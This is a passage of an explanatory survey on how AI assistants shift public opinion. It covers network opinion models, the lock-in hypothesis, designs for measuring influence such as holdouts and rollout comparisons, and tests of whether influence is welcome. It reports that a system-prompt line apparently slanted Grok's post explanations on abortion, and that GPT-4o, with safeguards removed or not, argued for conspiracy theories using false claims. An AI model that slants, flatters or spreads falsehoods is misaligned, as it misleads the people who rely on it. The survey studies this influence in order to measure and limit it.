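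Its main closed-form result compares the long-run shift with the one-off bias, the average change the AI would make by editing everyone's first opinion once. If everyone has the same *L* and equal influence, and the AI edits everything, the shift is *L* / (1 − *L*(1 − *a*)) times the one-off bias. With *a* = 0.05, this factor is 6.2 at *L* = 0.9 but 0.95 at *L* = 0.5, so the network slightly shrinks the bias when people are stubborn enough.

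The researchers then dropped some of these assumptions. They simulated opinions on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links, and applied Gemma's measured edits to the posts of 60% of the users. Average opinion moved in the direction of the AI's bias, and further when the simulated users were less stubborn. The largest shift was 8.9 times the one-off bias.

This simulation uses a real network and real edits, but it simulates people's reactions. Nobody measured whether a slightly more enthusiastic post changes a reader's mind, or whether writers would accept the edits. The paper calls for a large user study on a real platform.

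Its last test examined a deployed feature, X's "Explain this post" button, which has Grok provide context for other people's posts. The researchers recreated the feature from X's published instructions and ran it five times on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok's claims supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 38). Removing a guideline to challenge "mainstream narratives" left no statistically significant bias. The posts were all about abortion and dated from 2016, so the gap may differ in size on other subjects. Still, the test shows that one sentence in a system prompt can slant how people understand each other's posts.

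### An AI that learns from the people it influences

Real language models are not fixed sources. They learn from human text, and more and more of that text repeats what earlier models produced. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add this loop to the DeGroot model. In each round, the AI's position *A*(*t*) moves toward a weighted average of people's current opinions:

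*A*(*t*+1) = *ρ* × *A*(*t*) + (1 − *ρ*) × [*α*₁*x*₁(*t*) + … + *α*ₙ*x*ₙ(*t*)]

Each weight *α*ᵢ is person *i*'s share of the training data, so the weights add up to 1. The number *ρ* lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means faster updating. People then average the AI's output with what they hear from one another.

This AI has no opinion of its own, so the population ends up with a weighted average of people's first opinions, and the AI influences the result only by changing the weights. In one version of the model, the population has a majority and a minority who mostly talk among themselves. Even without the AI, this segregation gives the majority too much weight. A majority of 60% can end up with almost 69% of the influence if the groups rarely mix. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the majority supplies more than 69% of the AI's training weight, the AI moves the population further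 from the best available estimate, and more segregation makes the error worse.

Giving the minority extra weight in training is an unreliable remedy. When people rely only slightly on the AI, the extra weight helps at intermediate levels of segregation but does harm when the groups mix freely or hardly at all. Developers won't know exactly how segregated a society is or who relies on their product, so the paper looks for training weights that help across a range of conditions. Such weights exist if the AI updates slowly, but above a certain speed there are essentially none, because the AI keeps absorbing opinions it has just helped distort. In the paper's model, separate AIs that specialize in different communities' knowledge improve learning, and replacing them with a single global AI leaves the population worse informed on at least one topic.

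A chatbot could also lean while following its users' opinions. Suppose its position is always a distance *b* to one side of the current average opinion. In the uniform model, the long-run shift is *Lab* / (1 − *L*). With *a* = 0.05, this is 0.05*b* at *L* = 0.5 and 0.45*b* at *L* = 0.9, but almost 5*b* at *L* = 0.99. The shift can exceed *b* because the chatbot keeps moving ahead of its users, whereas an AI that never moves can't draw people past its own position. An auditor who compared the chatbot with public opinion each year would find the same small lean every time and might wrongly conclude that its influence wasn't accumulating.

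Personal assistants could have the opposite effect and slow changes in people's values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes assistants that each learn their user's values over time and pull the user back toward what they have learned. This pull resembles the attachment to initial opinions in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, except that the learned values slowly follow the user's. If changing circumstances would otherwise lead people to change their values, the assistants delay that change. Before-and-after surveys would show stability and miss this influence, which can only be detected by comparison with how people's values would have changed without the assistants.

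### Simulated populations of AI agents

Equation-based models leave out what people say, so some researchers simulate populations with language models, giving each agent a profile and letting the agents argue in ordinary language. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) created 200 agents based on Reddit users and added 80 that always argued against the majority. After 50 rounds, 35.2% of the simulated Reddit users opposed capitalism, compared with 2.0% in a run without the extra agents. The share opposing feminism was 0.5% with the extra agents and 0% without them.

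The same study reports a threshold of 40 agents on the topic of abortion. Adding five or 20 agents made no detectable difference to the 200 simulated users, but adding 40 did. This doesn't support a general rule that a campaign needs one account for every five people, because the result comes from one topic and the threshold could lie anywhere between 20 and 40. The study also classified each agent only as for, against or unclear, so it would miss small movements within a category. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, there is no threshold, and even a tiny share of social input has some effect.

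Another of He and colleagues' tests gives more direct evidence against the threshold. A single agent whose posts reached everyone raised opposition among 50 simulated users from 10.4% to 42.9%. A chatbot with 40 million users is much more like that agent than like 40 forum accounts.

A more basic problem is that people simulated by language models don't change their opinions the way real people do. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,788 people in groups of four. Each person gave a private opinion, discussed the topic with each of the other three in turn, and gave their opinion again. The researchers then had language models play the same people, using their backgrounds and starting opinions. Opinions converged much more strongly in the simulated groups than in the real ones. Training the models on human discussions reduced the difference, but the simulated opinion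 changes still didn't match the real ones.

Other studies have also found that LLM agents are easily swayed. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), agents drifted into agreement even from polarized starting positions. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to conversations between agents and found an average *L* above 0.8 for every type of agent. As *L* rises from 0.8 to 1, the AI's long-run weight climbs from 17% to 100%, so a simulation with such agents will tend to produce large effects whether or not people are as easily swayed.

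Researchers rarely check these simulations against human behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviewed 35 papers and found that 15 relied solely on subjective judgements of whether the simulation seemed believable. Simpler simulations have a similar problem, since their results can depend on what the researchers assume. In *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (Bossens, Feng and Ong, 2024), propaganda AIs typically convince half of the simulated humans, but the researchers gave the AIs advantages such as faster messaging and more influence on recommendations.

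*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and AI agents played a game that required them to agree on descriptions. When agents made up an eighth of the group, they seemed to adapt to the humans and strengthened agreement by 8%. At intermediate shares, the agents disrupted agreement, and when they made up three-quarters of the group, the humans adapted to them. The eighth-share condition had only three agents, and settling on a description is much easier than changing a political belief. Still, the result suggests that one fixed value of *a* or *L* may not describe a population in which the number of AI participants is growing.

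### How well the models fit real opinions

Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, tuned four models to early waves of the European Social Survey, then used them to predict each later wave from the one before. They compared these predictions with a forecast that opinions would stay the same. The models had performed well on simulated data but failed on the survey. Most had learned during tuning to "freeze", or copy the previous wave.

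Moor-Smith and Carpentras may go too far in concluding that real opinion change appears completely incompatible with the models they tested. In their own simulations, a forecast of no change sometimes beat even the model that had generated the data, because the model's random variation outweighed the small changes being predicted. National opinion often moves little between surveys, and some of the movement comes from events that no model of conversation includes. The test gives a strong reason not to use these models for forecasting, but only a weak reason to doubt that people influence each other in roughly the ways the models describe.

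The four models didn't include DeGroot or Friedkin-Johnsen. Two of the four assume that people listen only to those whose opinions are close to their own. Under that assumption, an AI with a distant position has no effect, while in the Friedkin-Johnsen model its influence grows with distance. The choice between that assumption and the Friedkin-Johnsen model could easily matter more than the value of *a*.

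The Friedkin-Johnsen model has a better record in small settings. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* cites supporting studies, including work on small groups, book clubs and the negotiations over the Paris climate agreement. A researcher can ask everyone in a book club for their first opinion and watch who talks to whom, but no one has comparable data for a country. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that a newer model called OpinioNet has outperformed Friedkin-Johnsen on social media, but this doesn't show that either model is accurate enough to use.

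For the invented country, then, these models give only a range for the average shift. If users and non-users settle 0.034 SD apart, the average shift could be 0.027 SD or 0.136 SD, and the theory doesn't determine which. Measuring how far non-users have moved would narrow that range more than any refinement of the equations.

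## Checking estimates against population data

The network models give a fivefold range for the average shift in the invented country, and only data on what its people believe can narrow it. Someone checking an estimate has to find or create a difference in exposure that doesn't depend on people's opinions. Comparing users with non-users isn't enough, because the two groups differed to begin with and talk to each other every day.

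### Keeping some users on another version

A provider can create such a difference with a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who keep the old version when everyone else gets the new one. In the invented country, it could leave 5% of users, or 2 million people, on the old version and survey both groups for a year. Because the provider chooses the holdout at random, the comparison requires only that the new version doesn't affect who answers the survey and that its users don't pass its influence on to the holdout.

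Researchers ran this kind of experiment on Facebook during the 2020 US presidential election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, they cut the content that 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. This had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims. OpenAI's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) combines an analysis of more than 3 million conversations with a 28-day randomized trial in which 981 people used different configurations of ChatGPT. The trial studied loneliness and dependence, but the same design would work for political beliefs.

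Some people in a holdout will tire of the old version and switch to a competitor. Analyzing everyone by the version they were assigned keeps the comparison fair, but the switching reduces the difference in exposure between the groups, which shrinks the measured effect.

### How many people it takes

The 16/*d*² rule for the number of people in each group ignores what their earlier answers reveal. Including those answers gives:

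*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − *R*²) / *d*²

The first part, 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounds to the 16 in the simpler rule, and *R*² is the share of the variation in final answers that people's earlier answers explain. Without earlier answers, *R*² is zero, and detecting an effect of 0.034 SD takes about 13,600 people per group.

Velez and colleagues needed fewer people because they had asked participants about a basic income repeatedly before the experiment began. Their standard error of 0.018 SD, from 2,566 people, implies that the earlier answers and a few other facts about participants explained about 79% of the variation, which lowers the requirement to about 2,800 per group. Their groups had only about 1,150 and 1,400 people at the end, so an ordinary two-sided test would have detected a true effect of 0.034 SD slightly less than half the time.

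Halving an effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Detecting the direct shift across all adults in the invented country, 0.0136 SD, would take about 85,000 people per group if the analysis doesn't use their earlier answers, and 17,500 if it does. If one person in a hundred answers the survey, a holdout of 2 million yields only 20,000 responses, probably from unusually keen users.

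### Rollouts that reach some places first

Companies often launch a feature in some countries before others. A difference-in-differences analysis compares the change in opinion in countries that got the feature with the change over the same period in countries that didn't. If support for a basic income rises by 0.05 SD in the first group and 0.02 SD in the second, the estimated effect is 0.03 SD. The estimate depends on the assumption, called parallel trends, that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

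In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used this method on Change.org, a petition website. In 2023, the site gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. Over those weeks, access made the median petition 54 words (49%) longer and raised the average similarity between petitions by 23%. Independent raters found petitions from users with access better written and more persuasive, but these petitions were no more likely to attract ten signatures or a first comment.

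This is a well-controlled study of text. The countries had followed parallel trends before the launch, and a second analysis that added New Zealand and India as comparisons gave similar results. People in every country could use other AI tools, which would bias the estimate only if that use changed differently in Australia than in the comparison countries during the eleven weeks.

The same method is harder to apply to beliefs, because beliefs in different regions diverge for local reasons, such as a factory closing or a popular governor resigning. Suppose such events typically move a region's average by 0.05 SD over the study period. Detecting an effect of 0.034 SD then takes about 34 regions with the assistant and 34 without, even if the researcher surveys every adult in them.

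### What Fox News did to voting

Fox News, a conservative cable channel, launched in October 1996, and by November 2000 about 20% of US towns with cable could receive it. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) used data from 9,256 towns to compare the change in the Republican share of the presidential vote between towns that had the channel and towns that didn't. Republicans gained an extra 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in towns with Fox News, or about 200,000 votes nationwide by their estimate.

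Much of the variation in which towns carried Fox News came from the timing of its deals with cable companies, which makes it less likely that the channel had just expanded into towns that were already becoming more conservative. One cable company that had absorbed another that signed early carried the channel in 32.5% of its towns, while a company that signed late carried it in 7.5%. DellaVigna and Kaplan also ran a placebo test, checking for an apparent effect on elections held before the channel existed, and found none. But an earlier draft of their paper had found no effect of Fox News, so the result was sensitive to the data or the method.

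The estimate of how persuasive Fox News was depends heavily on who counts as a viewer. About 17% of people in one set of survey data said they had watched the channel in the past week, but only 3.5% recorded a full half-hour in a viewing diary. The broad measure implies that Fox News persuaded 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, and the narrow one implies 11% to 28%. An estimate for chatbots based on a count of users would have the same uncertainty.

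*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) found that nearly 40% of the towns in the earlier study's comparison group actually had Fox News. This kind of error makes the channel's effect look smaller than it is. If everyone in the first group and 40% of the comparison group have the channel, the difference between the groups is only 60% of its effect. Comparisons between regions with and without an AI assistant will have the same problem, because people in the regions without it can use a competitor's.

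Once nearly every town had Fox News, researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it, so Martin and Yurukoglu compared channel numbers. People watch a channel more when it has a low number, and the numbers depended largely on when each cable system had a free slot. A typical drop in channel number led to 2.5 more minutes of Fox News a week and raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 points among the people whose viewing it changed. To check that low numbers didn't go to conservative towns, they looked at local satellite subscribers, who all saw the same national line-up. Satellite viewing of Fox News was unrelated to its channel number on the local cable system.

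An equivalent for AI would be something trivial that changes how much people use an assistant, such as a phone maker's choice of default. The comparison works only if the default affects political beliefs solely through use of the assistant. It would fail if, for instance, the maker set different defaults on cheap and expensive phones, because richer and poorer buyers differ in their politics.

### Bans, outages and paid breaks

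An outage takes an assistant away from everyone at once, but it usually lasts only hours. That can change how many emails people write, but it is far too short to affect their views on a policy such as basic income.

Bans last longer. Italy banned ChatGPT in spring 2023 over privacy concerns, and several economists compared Italian software developers with developers elsewhere. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that productivity immediately fell by 8.7%, but warned that this figure was probably too low because some Italians got around the ban with virtual private networks. If 30% of users do so, the comparison shows only 70% of the effect on people who lose access. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that output fell only briefly and attributed this to such workarounds. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) adds that GitHub Copilot,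 a coding assistant powered by OpenAI, remained available, so Italy had banned only one AI product.

For beliefs, a ban has two further problems. It makes news, and the debate about it could itself change opinions. Beliefs also don't revert when access ends. If a slanted assistant has already persuaded someone, taking it away mainly shows how fast the effect fades.

Researchers can also pay people to stop using a product. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and paid the rest $25 to deactivate for one week. The six-week offer cut daily use by about 83% relative to the comparison group.

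Leaving Facebook lowered people's knowledge of recent news by 0.098 SD and their political participation, most of it online, by 0.167 SD. Effects on polarization, trust in the election and turnout were close to zero. For polarization on issues, the confidence intervals rule out effects of 0.04 SD or more in either direction. The effect of eight weeks of covert arguments was only slightly smaller than that limit, at 0.034 SD, so even a study of this size is barely precise enough to measure such effects.

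The volunteers were also unusual, since Facebook had shown invitations to 10.6 million users to find them. People who left Facebook spent some of that time on other apps, so the study measured the effect of Facebook compared with whatever replaced it. In the Facebook group with the longer break, 91% completed the final survey, compared with 89% of the others. If the extra respondents differed from the rest by 0.5 SD, that gap alone would create a false effect of about 0.01 SD. Allcott and colleagues checked for serious bias from this and thought it unlikely.

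### Small effects in the field, and slow ones

Velez and colleagues cite two studies that pooled experiments on campaigning. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck pooled 59 experiments on political advertising, and Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on contact with voters in general elections. Both described the persuasive effects as small or minimal. The effects in survey experiments with chatbots are far larger, and only part of the difference arises because people in ordinary life miss the message or get a shorter version of it.

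Other sources of information also compete with the message. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels. The timing of measurement matters too, since researchers in a laboratory usually measure beliefs within minutes of the message, while an election may come weeks later. Many field experiments change only a small part of what people experience. The Facebook users who saw a third fewer like-minded posts still saw the other two-thirds, and they had seen the full amount for years beforehand.

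A small field effect doesn't rule out a large influence over time. Suppose an assistant moves its users' beliefs by 0.005 SD a month and none of the effect fades. After six weeks the shift would be less than 0.01 SD, which an experiment would almost certainly fail to detect, but after five years it would be 0.3 SD. A laboratory experiment wouldn't detect the effect either, because no single conversation changes beliefs much.

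If years of Facebook use had made someone more partisan, six weeks of paid deactivation might not undo it. SIEPR's *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge* quotes Gentzkow as saying that the platforms may have contributed to polarization in the past even if their use just before the election had little effect. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that Americans' hostility to the opposing party has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. Even a cause responsible for all of that growth would be hard to detect in an experiment lasting a few weeks.

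Martin and Yurukoglu's model suggests that a regulator who measured Fox News's influence only in 2000 would have had a badly outdated estimate by 2008. It implies that removing the channel would have lowered the Republican vote share by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The increase came from a growing audience and a more conservative slant, so it isn't evidence that the effects of repeated exposure accumulate. These figures also depend on the model's assumptions about how viewers' ideologies change, unlike the 0.3-point estimate from channel positions.

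### Before and after a new model

When a model reaches everyone at once, researchers can only compare people before and after its release. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using millions of comments from Reddit's largest political forum. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, liberal-leaning authors posted more liberal comments and conservative-leaning authors posted more conservative ones. The average change was enough to move the median author on each side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Comments also became less hostile.

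The release came three weeks after the US midterm elections, which might have caused the rise instead, but several tests suggested that neither the elections nor wider trends on Reddit were responsible. A bigger difficulty is that the forum could have become more polarized without anyone changing their mind. The rise was concentrated among less active users, whose comments showed the strongest signs of AI help, and AI-assisted comments tended to echo the post they were answering.

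### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for an effect that would build up over successive models. They suggest that AI systems learn beliefs from people, repeat them with added authority, and then learn from people who are now more confident in them. This feedback would reduce diversity of opinion and could leave a population permanently holding a false belief.

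In the mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. In every round, each person makes a new, noisy measurement without talking to the others. The AI then combines everyone's estimates and announces the result. It gives more weight to confident estimates, but counts each person's confidence at only a fraction *λ*₁ of its stated value. Each person combines the AI's result with their own measurements, counting the AI's confidence at a fraction *λ*₂ of its stated value.

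The error comes from double counting, because people treat the AI's answer as independent evidence when it already contains their own earlier reports. One unit of a person's confidence adds *λ*₁ to the AI's, which then adds *λ*₁*λ*₂ to that of each of the *N* − 1 people. The total that comes back is:

(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂

If this value is below 1, the recycled confidence fades and new measurements eventually bring everyone's estimate to the truth. If it is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add only a fixed amount per round, so early mistakes outweigh later evidence. Qiu and colleagues prove that nobody's estimate then settles on the truth.

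With 100 people, the threshold is crossed when both fractions are just over 0.1. With 40 million users and the same fractions, the total would be about 400,000. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as a group grows, and the result depends heavily on how fast it shrinks. If the AI divides a fixed amount of attention equally among its users, *λ*₁ is 1/(*N* − 1) and the total is *λ*₂. Lock-in then requires people to treat the AI's confidence as worth more than its stated value. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of its users, both of which work against lock-in.

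Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model and had them consult an AI authority that summarized the group's views. On all four topics, the simulated people ended up close to one extreme. This adds little evidence about real people, who converge much less readily than language models simulating them.

Their main evidence comes from WildChat, the public collection of chats, which includes 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models over about a year. They used language models to extract concepts such as "climate change" from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. For most of their tests, they kept only the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

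To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch of the concept tree containing both. A pair scores 1 if the concepts are unrelated, meaning that only the whole tree contains both, and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, a score of 0.5 means a typical pair shares a branch of about 1,000.

They then tested two predictions: that diversity would fall over time, and that it would start to fall faster when the site switched to a newer version of a model. For the second, they fitted separate curves to the data before and after each switch and looked for a sudden change in slope. Most other influences on users change gradually, so they shouldn't change the slope suddenly on the date of a switch.

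| Test | Result on the main measure | Contrary or unclear results |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in GPT-4 conversations | Diversity fell | |
| Trend in GPT-3.5 conversations | Diversity **rose** | It fell when all concepts were included |
| Switch to a new GPT-4, January 2024 version | Turned downward | |
| Switch to a new GPT-3.5, June 2023 version | Turned downward | |
| Switch to a new GPT-3.5, January 2024 version | Turned downward | Three other measures showed no clear change, and a fourth pointed upward |
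| Same heavy users before and after switches | Fell, but not significantly | All six measures fell, two of them significantly |

The downward turns in diversity at all three switches are the best evidence for the hypothesis. Diversity rose in GPT-3.5 conversations, which is the clearest evidence against it, though Qiu and colleagues call this result ambiguous. People may discover more uses for a chatbot over time, which would raise diversity, and some kinds of work may have moved from one model to the other.

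Changes in who used the chatbot could also explain some of the results. If people with unusual interests found a new version less helpful and left, diversity would fall even if nobody's ideas had narrowed. The comparison in the last row addresses this by following the top 1% of users and adjusting for who they are, but it is much less conclusive than the rest and doesn't cover the remaining 99% of users. Competing chatbots could also have drawn people away, but a competitor's launch would create a kink only if it coincided with a switch.

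The kink test doesn't rule out a change in the model as the cause of the kink. A new version may be better at some tasks or refuse more moral questions, and users would then ask it about different things from the day it was released. That would produce the same kink without any feedback loop. A narrower range of topics in people's questions also doesn't imply a narrower range of beliefs, since two people who both ask about abortion may hold opposite views.

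Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. They recommend that AI companies run randomized experiments. They also suggest that outsiders could create a holdout group without the provider's help, using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for a random half of volunteers.

### Words that people picked up

There is firmer evidence that AI has changed how people talk. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied words that ChatGPT overused, such as "delve" and "meticulous", in 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged to be unscripted. They chose unscripted speech because a writer can paste in a chatbot's word without adopting it.

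A synthetic control estimates how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. It is a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. It excludes close synonyms such as "explore", because if people say "delve" instead of "explore", ChatGPT has affected both words. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above the synthetic control 13 to 18 months after the release (95% interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

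A randomized experiment with 496 people supports the causal claim. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When they later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

This shows that one model's habits can spread through a population within two years. But a 44% rise in the use of "delve" can't be converted into a shift in beliefs measured in SD, because people have reasons to resist a new political belief that they don't have for a new verb. The belief might require them to give up an opinion, disagree with friends or vote differently. A slant also has no marker as distinctive as "delve", for which almost any increase points to one source.

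The rise in "delve" later reversed. By the end of the data, its use was 15% below the synthetic control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a general sample. Newer models used the word less, and people had learned to recognize it as a sign of AI. Someone who measured only at the end might have concluded that ChatGPT made people say it less, which would be partly true but would miss the earlier rise.

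### Spillover, shocks and changing surveys

Interference, the spread of an effect to people in the comparison group, can bias estimates from most of these designs. *Social influence and political mobilization* summarizes a 2010 experiment that randomized voting messages to 61 million Facebook users. About 60,000 more people voted because they received a message, and another 280,000 voted because a close friend received one. An estimate that counted only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the total.

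Randomizing whole regions as well as individuals makes this spillover measurable. Suppose the provider releases the tilted update in some regions of the invented country and not in others, and people talk mostly within their own region. The researcher compares *non-users* in the two sets of regions. In the network model, these two groups should differ by about 0.014 SD if the weight on social input is 0.5, and by about 0.12 SD if it is 0.9. With regional drift of 0.05 SD, a handful of regions on each side could be enough to detect the larger difference, but detecting the smaller one would take more than 200 on each side.

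Comparing two groups removes the effect of an event such as a recession if it affects both equally, which may not happen when one region depends on tourism and the other on farming. A before-and-after comparison doesn't remove the effect. Researchers can repeat the analysis with false release dates, as Yakura and colleagues did, to see how often ordinary events produce an equally large change.

Changes in a survey can also look like changes in opinion. Suppose two parties' supporters differ by 1.5 SD on a basic income, and one party's share of respondents slips from 50% to 48% because fewer of its supporters answer. Average opinion appears to move by 0.03 SD, nearly as much as in the eight-week experiment, although nobody has changed their mind. Weighting the answers by party corrects for this, but only if the supporters who still answer resemble those who stopped. A new question wording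 or a move from telephone to online interviews can also shift the average, so a long-running measurement should keep some questions and methods fixed.

### Dividing the effect among providers

Even a perfect measurement of AI's total influence doesn't show how much each provider contributed. Suppose assistants A and B lean the same way. Either alone would move the population by 0.03 SD, but together they move it by only 0.04 SD, because many people hear the same argument from both. If A runs a holdout while B keeps running, A will measure an effect of 0.01 SD, and B will get the same result from its own holdout while A keeps running. Each can truthfully report 0.01 SD, but the two reports add up to 0.02 SD, half of the real total.

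One solution from game theory, the Shapley value, averages each provider's contribution over every order in which the providers could have arrived. A contributes 0.03 SD if it arrives first and 0.01 SD if it arrives second, for an average of 0.02 SD. B's average is the same, so the two shares add up to 0.04 SD. This is one possible convention for dividing responsibility.

It also needs data that rarely exist. With two providers, the researcher must know what people would believe with neither, with A alone, with B alone and with both. With six providers there are 64 combinations, and only one of them occurs at a time. Yakura and colleagues benefited from a period of about 18 months when a single model, GPT-3.5, dominated the market. Now that people use several assistants, which may draw on the same websites, a population survey can at best detect their combined effect. Estimating one provider's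 share will probably require simultaneous holdouts at several companies.

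## Separating welcome from unwelcome influence

Knowing how much influence each provider had doesn't settle how much of it is worth preventing. Suppose one user learns the true result of an employment trial, another believes a false rumour about it, and their support for a basic income moves equally far. Both changes add the same amount to net and gross shift, so a provider trying to minimise either number would have a reason to stop teaching people things. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, warn that models rewarded for leaving users' views alone might prevent users from changing their minds even when the users want to.

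A limit on influence needs a test for which changes in belief count against it. The test could be whether beliefs became more accurate, whether people would endorse the change on reflection, or whether the change came about through a process that people already accept as fair.

### Whether beliefs become more accurate

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues had 1,147 UK residents research two of four political topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and others a search engine. Before and after, participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on all four topics, so the two they hadn't researched served as a comparison. Research increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones,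 by almost the same amount with either tool.

The study found no sign of a difference between chatbots and search, which is weaker than showing that their effects are almost the same. Research improved beliefs by 0.26 on the study's statistical scale, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could therefore have been about a third less effective than search or about 50% more effective. Luettgau and colleagues count this as equivalence because the interval encloses the range they had declared negligible, but the usual test requires the interval to fit *inside* that range.

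In a second experiment with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to persuade or flatter users had no detectable effect on their beliefs. This is surprising, given how effective persuasive chatbots have been in other studies. The task may explain the result, since participants were looking up facts for themselves. Luettgau and colleagues also note that they tested short sessions with older models, none of which had a reputation for strong slant.

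Conversations about conspiracy theories provide better evidence that chatbots can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied 2,190 believers and found that arguing with a chatbot cut their belief by about 20%, and that the effect lasted two months.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tried this on events so recent that little corrective evidence was available. One experiment took place days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, which some Democrats thought was faked and some Republicans thought was an inside job. Among 789 US adults, a five-turn conversation reduced such beliefs by 0.38 SD compared with discussing something irrelevant or reading a fact sheet.

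Chatbots can also make beliefs less accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
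|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

OpenAI's ordinary safeguards didn't noticeably help, but one sentence about accuracy cut the harmful effect by roughly two-thirds and left the helpful effect about the same. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. Arguing against a theory greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, while arguing for it had little effect on them.

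These effects look very large in SD units because the study admitted only people who started between 25 and 75, so their first answers varied little and the SD was small. The 12.1-point drop is 1.06 SD, almost three times the 0.38 SD in the experiment on the Trump theories. Pooling such trials requires checking which group's SD each one used.

An accuracy test must also account for confidence. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, gave people hard questions, chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong, and let them decline to answer. With AI available, people almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident.

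A simple way to include confidence is to ask how probable people think a statement is and compute

error = (*b* − *t*)²

where *b* is the probability they give and *t* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who says 50% has an error of 0.25 either way. Suppose an assistant moves such people to 90% confidence in whatever it tells them. Their error falls to 0.01 when it is right and rises to 0.81 when it is wrong. If it is right 60% of the time, the average error is 0.33, and its users are worse off than when they had no idea, although most of them moved in the right direction. It has to be right 70% of the time to break even.

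Whether an AI system's influence is welcome varies by product. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026), in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, also found a problem with AI summaries. Both tests examined answers rather than what readers came to believe, but far more people read the summaries than ask a chatbot about politics.

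### Whether people would endorse the change

An assistant could make someone's beliefs more accurate by frightening them, and that person might resent it if they found out. Influence passes the endorsement test if the person, after learning how their belief had changed and having time to think about it, would want to keep the new one. The test is attractive because it leaves the judgment to the person whose belief it is.

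People's immediate verdict is a poor guide, however, because a satisfaction survey can favour a chatbot that misleads them. In the experiment with the unguarded GPT-4o, participants whose chatbot argued for the conspiracy theory rated its arguments as stronger than did those whose chatbot argued against it. They also said it gave them more new information, and their trust in AI rose more. The two groups considered their chatbots about equally unbiased.

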